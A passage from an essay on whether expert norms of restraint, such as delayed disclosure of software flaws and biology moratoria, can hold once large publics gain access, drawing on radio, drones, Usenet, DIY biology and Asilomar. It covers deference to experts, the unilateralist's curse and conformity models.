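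Expectations like these are hard to maintain when compliance is invisible. A published exploit is public, but nobody sees the person who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Suppose 999,000 people in a million hold back and 1,000 do not. If everyone hears of every breach but only one in 1,000 of those who held back mentions it, the public sees 1,000 breaches and 999 cases of restraint. Compliance then appears to be about 50% when it is actually 99.9%. Someone who would follow the norm only if most others did might then stop, which would lower actual compliance.

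Telling people what others think they should do may not make up for this. In an experiment Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009, people decided how to share money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done or thought was right. When the two conflicted, what others had done influenced them more.

Software disclosure partly solves the problem of invisible restraint because its secrets are eventually published. When a patch comes out, the announcement can credit the finder and give the date of the private report, which shows that the finder waited. Project Zero can also publish the share of flaws that vendors fixed in time. A biologist who permanently gives up a dangerous experiment leaves no such record, and announcing the decision may draw attention to the idea. Colleagues in a small field can still learn of it in conversation, but strangers cannot. When restraint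 must stay secret permanently, a norm can probably last only among people who would follow it anyway or who trust someone else's count of those who do.

### Is the problem size or anonymity?

Personal *contact* weakens as a field grows, and knowing who its members are does little to help. Nobody can talk to a million people, and a worried colleague becomes less likely to hear of a plan in time. The information that contact provides scales better, because journals, noticeboards and blacklists can spread it widely if the people it concerns can be identified.

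*Reputation* depends much more on people being recognisable than on the size of the group. The maple syrup cartel keeps track of thousands of named producers, while students in anonymous groups of six cooperated 15% of the time when their partners kept changing. People can also build reputations under pseudonyms, as the researchers known as rain forest puppy and Jericho did. But they have little reason to protect a username they created that morning, compared with one they have kept for ten years.

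*Membership* has a different weakness in each of its two roles, informing people and excluding them. A large public is harder to inform than a small profession, although a message inside a widely used tool could reach most of it. Exclusion fails if the group cannot recognise the person it wants to keep out, or if that person needs nothing from the group. The second problem would remain even if every AI user posted under their real name, because many have no colleagues in the field, no grant and no plans to return, and so would lose little by being excluded.

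Moral motives do not depend on people being identifiable, so they could survive anonymity better than reputation does. But group size can still weaken them in the many people whose willingness to restrain themselves depends on what others do, because a larger group produces more visible breaches even when nearly everyone behaves well.

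## What happened when other expert pursuits opened to the public?

Radio operators, model-aircraft flyers, early internet users and biologists all had their own customs before large numbers of outsiders joined them. Radio is the best comparison, because the United States ran two radio services for the public at the same time and required an exam for only one.

### Amateur radio and citizens band

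Amateur radio operators talk across countries and oceans as a hobby, often with equipment they have built or modified. They need a licence and must regularly identify themselves on the air with a call sign that anyone can look up. According to the FCC's *Amateur Radio Service*, volunteers in the applicant's community run the written exams, using published questions. Beginners therefore usually meet experienced operators before they get a licence.

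The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, opened the modern citizens band (CB) in 1958 for brief, practical messages over short distances. CB users needed a licence and a call sign but took no exam. IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025) recounts that the service grew slowly until the 1973 oil crisis, when truckers began using it to find cheap diesel and avoid speed traps.

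The FCC issued 38,611 CB licences in 1958, gained about 1.5 million new licensees in 1975, and was receiving about 600,000 applications a month in 1976 (Quello, *CB Radio*, 1976). By June 1977 it was receiving a million a month, according to an FCC records form (1977). AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977) reported that more sets were sold in 1976 than in all previous years combined, so over half the sets ever sold were less than a year old.

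Newcomers to CB radio had little help in learning the rules. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) that a licence cost $4 but a copy of the regulations cost $5.35. An examiner spent about two minutes on each application. Many users gave nicknames such as Silver Fox and Bootlegger instead of their call signs, which accounted for a quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in the 1974 financial year. When inspectors checked trucks with CB radios, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence.

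Ignorance was part of the problem, but truckers who warned one another about police also had a good reason to stay anonymous. One trucker told Time that he couldn't make money if he did everything legally, and the magazine calculated that avoiding a few fines for overweight loads would pay for a $150 radio.

The FCC could do little to enforce its rules. It had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four, and a team could take an hour to find one violator. CB users paid $55,011 in fines in the 1974 financial year, or about five cents for each licence then in force. The FCC could not fine unlicensed users and sent most of them warning letters, so getting a licence, as the rules required, made a user easier to punish for breaking other rules.

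Congress closed this gap in 1978 and raised the maximum fine for most radio users from $100 to $2,000 per violation. Eschwege (1978), in *The Role of Field Operations in the Federal Communications Commission's Regulatory Structure*, cites an FCC study which found that visits by enforcement teams improved compliance and that more frequent visits would improve it further. GAO had found three years earlier that the improvement did not last. Both findings could be right if people behaved better only while they thought inspectors might be nearby.

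People who wanted to use CB as intended began to leave. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire, and 31% did not plan to renew. Of those who gave reasons, 80% mentioned channels crowded with chatter. If people who follow a norm leave because others break it, a smaller share of the remaining users follow it.

The FCC eventually changed many of the CB rules to match what people were doing. It banned idle chat in 1965 and removed it from the list of prohibited uses ten years later. A Justice Department memo described in the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020) called the CB regulations "virtually unenforceable". The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* (U.S. Congress, 1982) allowed the FCC to drop individual CB licences, which it did in 1983. It also stopped issuing call signs and suggested that users make their own from the letter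 K, their initials and their postcode, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Citizens Band Radio*. In 2017 it removed a 155-mile limit on CB conversations that users had almost never obeyed (CQ, 2017).

Amateur radio kept its exams and call signs but changed who ran the exams and what they tested. A 1982 law let experienced amateurs write and run the exams and watch for violations, because the FCC was losing staff. *"RFI Bill" Becomes Law; Amateur Radio Benefits!* (Clift, 1982) describes how the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the amateurs' national association, spent years lobbying for it. The league also wanted to let the FCC require a licence from anyone buying a transmitter, but Senate staff thought this was controversial enough to sink the bill. In 1991 the FCC stopped requiring Morse code for the entry-level licence, and in 2007 it dropped the requirement for all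 licences. The number of licensed amateurs rose from roughly 400,000 in the early 1980s to over 700,000 in recent years, an average of about 1.5% a year.

Today's monitors are volunteers whom ARRL trains and vets. They cannot punish anyone, but the FCC gives priority to cases they develop, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) and *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) together record 8,359 hours of listening and 21 advisory notices, or about one for every 400 hours. Many notices went to people who had transmitted on frequencies their class of licence did not cover.

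A notice is a polite warning, but consequences can follow. This Week in Amateur Radio's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* reports that a Pennsylvania man withdrew his licence renewal application after the FCC said it would first review the monitors' complaints, and he lost his right to transmit. After one international contest, 21 operators in 14 states received notices because their signals had strayed outside the permitted band.

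These figures suggest an orderly hobby, but they are not a compliance rate, because monitors hear only some of the traffic and may not write to everyone who breaks a rule. No comparable count exists for CB, where the FCC sent its teams to places with many complaints.

### Did the exam make the difference?

Much of the contrast between the two services could have arisen without any difference in norms. CB sets were cheap and ready to use, while amateur radio required study and, for most of its history, Morse code, so the people who took it up probably cared more about radio. Amateurs were allowed to talk for pleasure, but CB users broke their rules by doing so until 1975, and AMECO's guidebook *CB Rules & Regulations* (1976) still told them to avoid "lengthy or meaningless discussions". A ban on chatting would have been hard to enforce among amateurs too.

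Some CB users did keep their norms. In an early Time report, a woman called Sophie scolds a stranger on the air for not identifying himself. The SWLing Post's *The Halcyon Days of CB Radio* (2020) describes a well-organised group in one town in the 1970s whose members talked every evening and used both call signs and nicknames. This is one person's childhood memory, but it fits the experiments in which people cooperated far more when they kept meeting the same partner. A trucker passing through would have had no such relationship to protect.

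The FCC (1965) was already complaining years before the boom that violations, especially by individuals, were straining its enforcement, so size and speed do not explain everything either. The 1982 law also allowed volunteers to monitor CB on almost the same terms as amateur radio, but no lasting national programme seems to have developed. ARRL could recruit monitors through its members, local contacts and magazine. CB had clubs, and GAO had urged the FCC to use their influence, but many users did not belong to one.

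The easing of the Morse code requirement is the closest we have to a test of whether entry needs to be difficult. Amateur radio became much easier to enter without developing the widespread rule-breaking seen on CB, so the difficulty of Morse was probably not essential to keeping operators within the rules. The written exam, call signs and monitors all remained, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

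### From flying clubs to drones

Model aircraft used to be hard to fly. Beginners normally joined a club to avoid crashing an expensive model, and an instructor there taught them the safety rules along with the controls. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the main American association, had a national safety code, and a club could ban a reckless member from its field. In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a page of voluntary advice, which included staying below 400 feet and telling the airport before flying within three miles of it.

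Cheap drones removed the need for an instructor. A drone with satellite positioning can hover by itself, so a buyer can fly it within minutes of opening the box and never meet another flyer. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) had about 180,000 members in 2015. When the FAA opened a compulsory register that December, with a $5 fee, nearly 300,000 owners signed up in the first 30 days. The total passed 820,000 by May 2017 and one million in January 2018, counting commercial drones.

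A 2012 law barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that people flew for recreation under a national organisation's safety guidelines. In effect, Congress had left the hobby to its own norms just before most of the newcomers arrived. John Taylor, a hobbyist, argued that compulsory registration was such a rule, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the requirement for hobbyists. Congress restored registration that December. The next year it repealed the 2012 exemption and required a safety test for everyone who flies for fun.

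The test, which began in 2021, is free and online. People who get a question wrong see why and try again until they get it right, so unlike the radio exam, the test informs newcomers without keeping any out. Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced its Remote ID rule, which requires most drones to broadcast an identification number and the locations of the drone and its operator. Flyers at approved club sites are exempt.

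Remote ID broadcasts a drone's identity automatically, whereas a CB call sign worked only if the user chose to say it. The FCC considered an automatic identifier for CB in 1975 but expected that it would take six to eight years to reach most sets and that some users would disable it. Remote ID still depends on somebody receiving the broadcast, and in 2024 GAO found that local police knew little about the system or how to use it in investigations.

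Data on compliance are poor. The FAA received 238 reports of drones from pilots and others in 2014 and more than 650 in about the first seven months of 2015. It now receives over 100 a month near airports. But a pilot may mistake a bird or balloon for a drone, and some of the drones were flying legally. The AMA examined 764 of the early reports and found only 27 that described a near miss. It wanted to avoid regulation, so it had a reason to interpret the reports in drone users' favor, though anyone could check its count.

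If 1,200 reports a year each involved a different careless owner among a million, only 0.12% of owners would appear to be at fault. The true share of rule-breakers could be far higher, since most flights happen where no pilot would see them. Registration figures do not settle the question, because nobody knows exactly how many owners never registered. The registry also opened while sales were climbing, so simply comparing sightings before and after it opened would reveal little about its effect.

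In January 2025 a man flew a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica, California, to look at wildfire damage. He lost sight of it more than two kilometres away, and it hit a firefighting plane and made a hole in the wing. The crew landed safely, but the plane could not fly for several days during one of the worst fires in the city's history. He pleaded guilty to a federal offence. He was careless rather than malicious, and the prospect of a penalty had not deterred him.

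A few days later DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, removed the software block that had kept its drones out of many restricted areas in the United States. It replaced the block with a warning that operators could dismiss, and said the decision was theirs under the FAA's rules. The timing was a coincidence, since DJI had made a similar change in Europe the year before. The block had provided some of the restraint that a norm would have, even for owners who had never read a safety code.

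### Did newcomers ruin Usenet?

Two American universities started Usenet, a network of discussion groups, around 1980. It had no central owner, and each participating computer passed messages on to others. By 1988, about 11,000 sites were exchanging some 1,800 messages a day. Most users were at universities and technical companies.

New students arrived every September and broke the customs by posting in the wrong group, asking questions that others had answered many times, or advertising. Experienced users pointed them to guides and lists of frequently asked questions, and sometimes insulted them. A persistent offender could lose access, because other users could usually complain to the administrator of the offender's university computer. Longtime users remembered things settling down after a month or two.

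Consumer services then began selling access to anyone. In January 1994 a user named Dave Fischer joked that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". People still use the phrase "Eternal September" for a community that gains newcomers faster than it can teach them.

The online service America Online (AOL) seems to have given its members general access to Usenet only around March 1994, after Fischer made his joke. In the popular version of the story, AOL did this in September 1993 and its customers swamped Usenet. Another service, Delphi, had let its customers in before AOL did. AOL had about a million subscribers by August 1994, so it probably made the influx much bigger, but it cannot have caused the complaint that gave the period its name.

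Newcomers did not send the most notorious early spam either. In January 1994 a system administrator at a university in Michigan posted a religious warning to thousands of groups. That April two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in more than 5,000. Complaints repeatedly crashed the computers of the couple's internet provider, which closed their account. But the couple said the advertisement had brought in $100,000 of business, and they wrote a book advising others to do the same. The old sanctions were loss of access and public scorn, but the couple could buy new access elsewhere, and the scorn gave them publicity.

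There is good contemporary evidence that insiders thought the old ways of teaching newcomers had stopped working. In an official 1995 guide to online manners, Sally Hambridge of Intel explained that earlier users had "grown up" with the internet, while many new ones did not know its culture. But nobody appears to have measured rule-breaking on Usenet before and after the influx. The complaints come from established users, who had grumbled about newcomers every autumn for years and may have remembered the earlier period too fondly.

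Later research on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, suggests that rapid growth does not always do such damage. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, 2017) used over 45 million comments to study ten communities that Reddit had suddenly begun showing to all new users by default. Readers' ratings of the comments dipped at first but soon recovered, and complaints about quality did not become more frequent. Communities with strong moderation did better. Most Usenet groups had no one who could delete a post or ban an account, as Reddit's moderators can. The ten communities were also popular before they grew, so they may have been unusually well run.

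Usenet's volunteers did find one sanction that worked on a large scale. In August 1997 they began deleting every message sent through UUNET, one of the largest internet providers, because it had not dealt with customers who spammed. UUNET acted against the spam, and the volunteers stopped within a week. Thousands of anonymous users had little reason to fear Usenet's disapproval, but their provider had to keep its other customers happy. The drawback was that innocent customers lost their messages too.

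### Biology outside institutions

Amateur biology grew much more slowly. In 2008, about 25 people came to a pub near Boston for the first meeting of DIYbio, a network for people who do biology outside universities and companies. By 2013, its mailing list had a few thousand members. Shared laboratories such as Genspace in New York and BioCurious in California had opened in several cities, and their members split the cost of equipment they could not afford alone.

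Shared laboratories train and oversee amateur biologists, roughly as flying clubs did for model-makers. Newcomers take a safety class and work beside others who can see what they are doing, and the managers can refuse a project or exclude a member. These laboratories also fit Elinor Ostrom's idea of small groups inside a larger one, since each has its own rules but shares advice with the rest.

In 2011 amateur biologists from Europe and North America drew up two short codes of ethics at meetings in London and San Francisco. Both call for working safely, openly and only for peaceful purposes. The European code also calls for members to be modest about what they know and to listen carefully to other people's concerns. Neither code includes an enforcement procedure or a request to stop an experiment because others object. They are therefore statements of shared values rather than deference norms,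 though the European code comes close to being one.

DIYbio then set up a website in 2013 where amateurs could put questions to professional biosafety officers. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also sent agents to meet amateur groups and paid for a conference in California in 2012, so that amateurs would know whom to call if they saw something suspicious. This approach was friendlier than in 2004, when agents investigated the artist Steve Kurtz as a possible bioterrorist after finding harmless bacteria in his home. Some amateurs still worried that the FBI was recruiting informants. It is hard to tell whether the outreach prevented any harm, since a community without incidents may have had no dangerous members.

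The best-known survey of the field, *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), had 359 respondents. Only 8% worked exclusively at home, and the rest worked at least some of the time in shared laboratories or other group or professional spaces. The survey corrected the popular picture of lone amateurs making viruses in garages, but people who work alone and belong to no network were the least likely to receive it. If people working only at home were a tenth as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 47%.

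Some people outside the laboratories soon attracted more attention than those inside. At a conference in October 2017, the biohacker Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits to the public, injected himself with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. That month Tristan Roberts livestreamed himself injecting an untested gene therapy for HIV. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, whose company had supplied that therapy, injected himself with an experimental herpes treatment in front of an audience. None of the treatments is known to have worked.

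The US Food and Drug Administration warned in November 2017 that selling gene-therapy products for people to use on themselves was illegal. California later required sellers of gene-editing kits to state that the kits were not for self-administration. Zayner had second thoughts and said in 2018 that he expected somebody to get hurt eventually. Community laboratories had disapproved all along, but Zayner and Traywick did not depend on them for space or money, and the audience they wanted was online.

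These experiments mainly endangered the people who chose them, so they are weak evidence of how amateurs would treat a risk to everyone. A less dramatic incident that year is more relevant. German authorities tested gene-editing kits from Zayner's company and found disease-causing bacteria, some of them resistant to antibiotics, instead of the harmless laboratory strain the kits were supposed to contain. The European disease agency judged the risk to users low. Still, a careful amateur who followed the instructions could not have known about the contamination, so a code of ethics would not have helped.

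The US policy of July 2026 leaves most of this activity to voluntary norms because many community laboratories and most people working at home have no federal funding. The 2013 survey is too old to show how many amateurs now work with help from an AI model.

### Speed, identity and the harm from one breach

*Entry speed* matters because it affects how many experienced people are available to teach each newcomer. If a group grows by a factor of g in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up 1 − 1/g of it, which is half of a group that doubles and nine-tenths of one that grows tenfold. In amateur radio, newcomers have made up a few per cent of operators each year, even allowing for people who leave, so they could easily find an experienced operator. CB and drones grew too fast for that. The Reddit study shows that a community can absorb a rush of newcomers if moderators can remove bad posts,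 but nobody can remove a published exploit from everyone who has copied it.

Knowing people's identities helped when someone could link an act to a name and had some power over that person. Amateur radio's monitors met both conditions. The FCC had the names of millions of CB licensees but could seldom tell which of them was speaking. The FAA is now better placed with drones, provided that police learn to read the signals. Zayner used his real name and publicized what he did, but this did little to restrain him because he wanted the attention. Verifying AI users could fail for the same reason, since a verified person can still gain more from fame than they lose.

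The effect of *training* is harder to judge because the pursuits with the most teaching also had slower growth, keener members and clearer identities, and no one has separated these effects. Training probably works best when people cannot easily skip it. Beginners had to find a teacher to fly old model aircraft, but not to use drones or CB sets, and an AI agent that does the whole job is more like the drones and CB sets. Experts may not have noticed that a norm of theirs depended on the equipment being difficult to use.

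Training and identity did not prevent every serious breach, even in amateur radio. A licensed operator transmitted on a US Forest Service frequency while crews were directing the response to a wildfire in Idaho. By his own account he was trying to help by warning them about hazards near a radio site, but he trusted his own judgment over that of the people in charge. This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* (2025) reports that the FCC fined him $34,000, a record for an amateur.

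Most breaches in these pursuits did little damage. A rude CB user spoiled a channel for an evening, and a misplaced Usenet message wasted a few minutes of each reader's time. This is why amateur radio can succeed despite a steady trickle of violations. If 99.9% of 700,000 amateurs kept a rule, monitors could write to the other 700 one by one. Amateur radio is an encouraging precedent for norms against harms that build up gradually, but none of these groups had to keep a dangerous secret among all its members.

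## Should a large public defer to a small group of experts?

The radio amateur who interrupted the crews at the Idaho wildfire should clearly have deferred to them, because they knew more about the fire and a mistake could have killed people. It is less clear that a programmer at home should defer to a few hundred security researchers, or that a hobbyist should defer to the biologists who sign letters in *Science*. Experts can be wrong, are unelected, and have careers and companies to protect.

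### Why hold back at all?

The unilateralist's curse is one reason to hold back. A group does better under almost any rule that takes the decision away from its most optimistic member. Bostrom and colleagues compared several such rules for a group of five. Majority vote did nearly as well as deciding with knowledge of the act's true value, and even letting the tallest person decide avoided much of the loss.

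This is an argument against acting alone, and it gives experts no special authority. Deferring to experts in particular makes sense only if they also make smaller errors than other people. In the model used earlier, an ordinary person judging alone approves an act with a value of −1 about 16% of the time. An expert whose errors are half as large would approve it about 2% of the time. This advantage shrinks if the experts all share a mistake, and it may disappear if the disagreement is about values, where they have no special skill.

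Waiting also does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new technique will bring benefits worth 1 unit a month for ten years if it is safe, and do 1,000 units of damage if it is not. A three-month pause that is certain to reveal any danger gives up 3 units of benefit if the technique is safe, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.3%. If people could repair the damage, with a total loss of only 3 units, the pause would be worthwhile only if danger was more likely than not. A permanent ban gives up all 120 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 11%. Real pauses may not reveal the danger, which makes them less worthwhile than the one in this example.

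### Haven't lone dissenters often been right?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection to their principle. They concede it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone in the past had followed it, because mavericks began much of what people now call progress despite opposition from their contemporaries. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably thought a leak would do no good, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues also admitted that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation".

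One reply is that people may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget a larger number who did harm. Another is that the group whose views count may include more than the people able to act, and the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. This second reply is risky, because anyone with a secret can imagine that the public would support leaking it.

Their best reply is that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may no longer need that push. The draft also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. Many seemingly separate gambles on science might have been one big gamble that succeeded, in which case we can infer little about the next gamble from a long run of successes.

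The last two explanations have different implications. If past dissenters were lucky, people should start conforming more now. But if the curse was offsetting excess conformity, and some of that excess remains, removing the curse alone could make things worse. The draft compares this to wearing one new boot and one old moccasin.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes the concession much further. It points out that punishment, loyalty to friends, the instinct to conform and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything already hold dissenters back. It argues that a general principle of conformity would add to these pressures and slow progress in nearly every field. The essay holds that people already understand the dangers in the few fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the trouble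 there. It concludes that anyone who wants others to hold back should point to a specific harm.

Some of the essay's historical examples are weak. Harriet Tubman's opponents were slaveholders, not colleagues who had weighed the common good and disagreed with her. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983, prevented harm by holding back. Ignaz Semmelweis is a better example, because the doctors who rejected his advice to wash their hands were also trying to help patients.

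The claim that people already understand the dangers doesn't fit some cases well. Experts still disagree about the risk from the horsepox paper, and Dan Lorenc said he broke the PHP embargo to protect users. But it is reasonable to ask people to name a specific harm, and the biologists of 1974 met that standard by listing the experiments that worried them.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks how often it matters in practice. He thinks institutions usually deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. Markets similarly need entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think will fail.

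Armstrong thinks people should worry about the curse in rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He cites the flu researchers who defended their work with the ordinary tools of scientific review, which nobody had designed for a small chance of catastrophe. His argument suggests asking whether anyone can still catch a mistake after the act but before the harm. A working exploit posted online goes through none of the years of checks that a drug candidate does.

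### What does conformity cost scientists?

Deference can also prevent a group from learning that it is wrong. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) study this in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* with a computer model of ten scientists who repeatedly choose between two actions, such as two medical treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists start with random opinions about both. In each round, every scientist tries one treatment several times, then correctly updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

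The scientists also like to do what their colleagues do. If a colleagues used A in the last round and b used B, a scientist scores A as:

k(a − b) + the scientist's estimate of A's success rate

The score for B has the same form, with a and b swapped. The number k measures how much the scientist cares about conforming. Suppose k is 0.1 and a doctor thinks that A works 50% of the time and B 55%. If one more colleague uses A than B, then A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.45, so the doctor uses A despite believing that B is better.

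In randomly connected groups where treatment B really worked 55% of the time, the whole group settled on the better treatment in 96% of runs when there was almost no pressure to conform (k = 0.0005), but in only 55%, little better than chance, when k was 0.1. The scientists nearly always all ended up using the same treatment, but they all believed in it only about 16% of the time. With five treatments to choose from, they settled on the best one in just 19% of runs when k was 0.5, compared with more than 88% when there was no pressure.

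The pattern of connections matters too. At k = 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, reached the better treatment 87% of the time. Adding one person connected to everyone cut this to 57%. Conformity did less damage when B was much better than A, because the evidence was clearer and the reward for using B was larger.

This is a problem for the advice of Bostrom and colleagues to "comply in action, defy in thought". In the model, scientists who privately prefer B but use A produce no evidence about B for their colleagues to learn from. A moratorium has the same effect if it stops the experiments that could show whether the danger is real. Weatherall and O'Connor found that the harm was smaller if scientists fairly often ignored their colleagues and acted on their own beliefs. Small, well-contained experiments might provide the missing evidence during a real pause.

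However, trying the wrong treatment in this model only produces a few more failures. The model includes no disaster that could end the experiment for everyone, so it provides little evidence about whether to publish a method for making a dangerous virus. Weatherall and O'Connor also warn that many of their results depend on the model's settings, although they found that conformity was generally harmful under nearly all the settings.

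Conformity can also help when people share opinions but not data. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2010 that, in this case, following the majority can combine many people's independent information. Outsiders who hear experts' advice but cannot see their evidence are closer to this case, so they may lose little by deferring to experts, provided that the experts do not defer too much to one another.

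### Who set the agenda at Asilomar?

The experts at Asilomar in 1975 decided which dangers counted as well as how to handle them. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticises the experts for reducing the subject to laboratory accidents. They left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Nobody from the developing world attended. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

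Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions that the scientists had closed. That may overstate one conference's influence, since people also had newer reasons to object, such as the market power of seed companies. But the scientists had not settled those questions. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises a similar criticism by Shobita Parthasarathy, who adds that when poorer countries responded differently, Western scientists dismissed those countries' experience.

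Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reply that the organisers deliberately narrowed the agenda. Time was short, laboratory safety was urgent, and genetic engineering of people, animals and plants was too speculative to discuss usefully. A non-scientist who took part in 1975 brought many of the leaders back 25 years later. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the group agreed that the conference had succeeded only because of its narrow agenda. The same participant thought scientists were too self-interested to settle the wider questions.

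The organisers could reasonably ask colleagues to follow safety rules for particular experiments, but an agreement about laboratory safety gave them no authority to decide what farmers should grow.

They also had interests that most people there did not know about. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recounts that Paul Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the conference, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

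Members of the public could have taken part sooner. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent Berg just before the conference, reminding him that scientists had called for public discussion. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered the research in 1976 as a local public health issue. A panel of residents, none of them recombinant DNA researchers, studied it for months. They recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and involving the public did not lead to the ban that many scientists feared.

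### More voices in 2025, but fewer promises

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 invited a much broader group. Cobb, who took part, counts 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous communities. They produced 27 "entreaties", statements that each needed support from only a tenth of participants. People could sign one without agreeing with every detail.

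Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the two meetings' language. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the National Institutes of Health could turn into rules. The 2025 signatories asked other people to act but made no promise of their own for a regulator to build on.

The scientists of 1975 had one urgent topic and a moratorium to end, while the 2025 meeting had five broad themes and no deadline. The low threshold for publishing a statement also made strong commitments less likely, so the wider guest list may not explain the difference in outcome. Still, an outsider looking for what biologists expected of them would have found 27 documents, including two on conservation that mostly set out both sides. Cobb reports that, despite the broad agenda, nobody debated the editing of human embryos or research that makes viruses more dangerous,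 even though the organisers had specifically raised the second topic.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, warns that the public may go along with scientific self-regulation at first, but that it eventually produces "reactive distrust". If so, experts who write a norm alone could get it adopted quickly but struggle to extend it to millions of AI users.

### What does an outsider owe to a norm they did not make?

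Hardly any of the people who can now find a serious software flaw helped write the disclosure rules. The rest could fairly ask why they should have to follow a custom that Google, Microsoft and some security researchers argued out among themselves.

One argument for deferring is based on fairness. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' restraint owe them the same in return. Someone whose website stayed safe because other people kept quiet about a flaw has a reason to keep quiet about the next one. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that nobody can create an obligation by giving people benefits they never asked for. His objection is stronger for someone who finds a flaw in a product they do not use.

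Joseph Raz offered a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate for someone if they would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgment. A novice who cannot tell a minor flaw from a dangerous one would often do better to defer. An experienced researcher has less reason to, and neither has to defer on questions where the experts judge no better than anyone else.

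The strongest reason for users to hold back is that their actions could harm other people. A user had no say in the experts' norm, but the people whose data an exploit would expose have no say in the user's decision either. Someone who objects to rule by an unelected few can hardly fix the problem by deciding alone for everyone affected. The user owes restraint to the people at risk more than to the experts, whose norm is a useful guide to what restraint requires. The user can disagree with the norm and criticise it publicly while still following it.

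### A profession, a public institution or a majority?

A profession can usually judge technical danger best and respond fastest, but its members have their own interests. Biologists wanted to resume their experiments, and software vendors often prefer that nobody discuss their mistakes.

The experts' voting rule also matters. If any one of 15 experts can veto an act, the most pessimistic of them decides. If the act is beneficial, with a value of +1, and the experts' typical error is the same as before, they would block it about 93% of the time. A majority vote would block it only about once in 1,100 times. PHP's security team had a related problem when it worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix.

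A *public institution* can represent the people affected, hear appeals and answer to voters or courts. It may also be slow, badly informed or too close to the industry it regulates. Bostrom and colleagues add that deferring to national laws recreates the problem among countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the world. Ellsberg's case shows how poorly deference works when the institution itself has something to hide.

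A few extreme people cannot easily sway a majority vote, but the majority can still be wrong. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. It is also unclear who should vote. The people able to act may be unusually enthusiastic. Letting everyone affected vote would be more democratic, but a vote on a secret flaw would reveal it.

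Experts are therefore best placed to advise on whether an act is dangerous and how long a fix will take. A public body has a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable and to hear complaints about the experts. When a public body has no time to do this, as with a newly found flaw, the experts' request must be modest enough to deserve compliance without that body's approval.

### When is deference easiest to justify?

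A request to hold back burdens people least when it covers a narrow act and has an end date. These limits also reduce the damage if the experts are wrong. Waiting makes most sense when the feared harm is severe and irreversible. When experts state their reasons, outsiders can check whether they are protecting the public or themselves. Dissenters who have a way to object can use it instead of breaking the norm.

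| Request | Scope | Feared harm | Stated reasons | End date | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1974 | Two types of experiment | Severe but unproven | Yes, in a public letter | None fixed, but a meeting promised early the next year | At a conference, by invitation |
| 90-day wait before publishing a flaw | One flaw | Varies by flaw | Yes, in a public policy | Yes | Publish after the deadline |
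| Not building mirror bacteria | One kind of organism | Severe and perhaps global | Yes, in *Science* | None, unless evidence shows they are safe | Journals and open debate |
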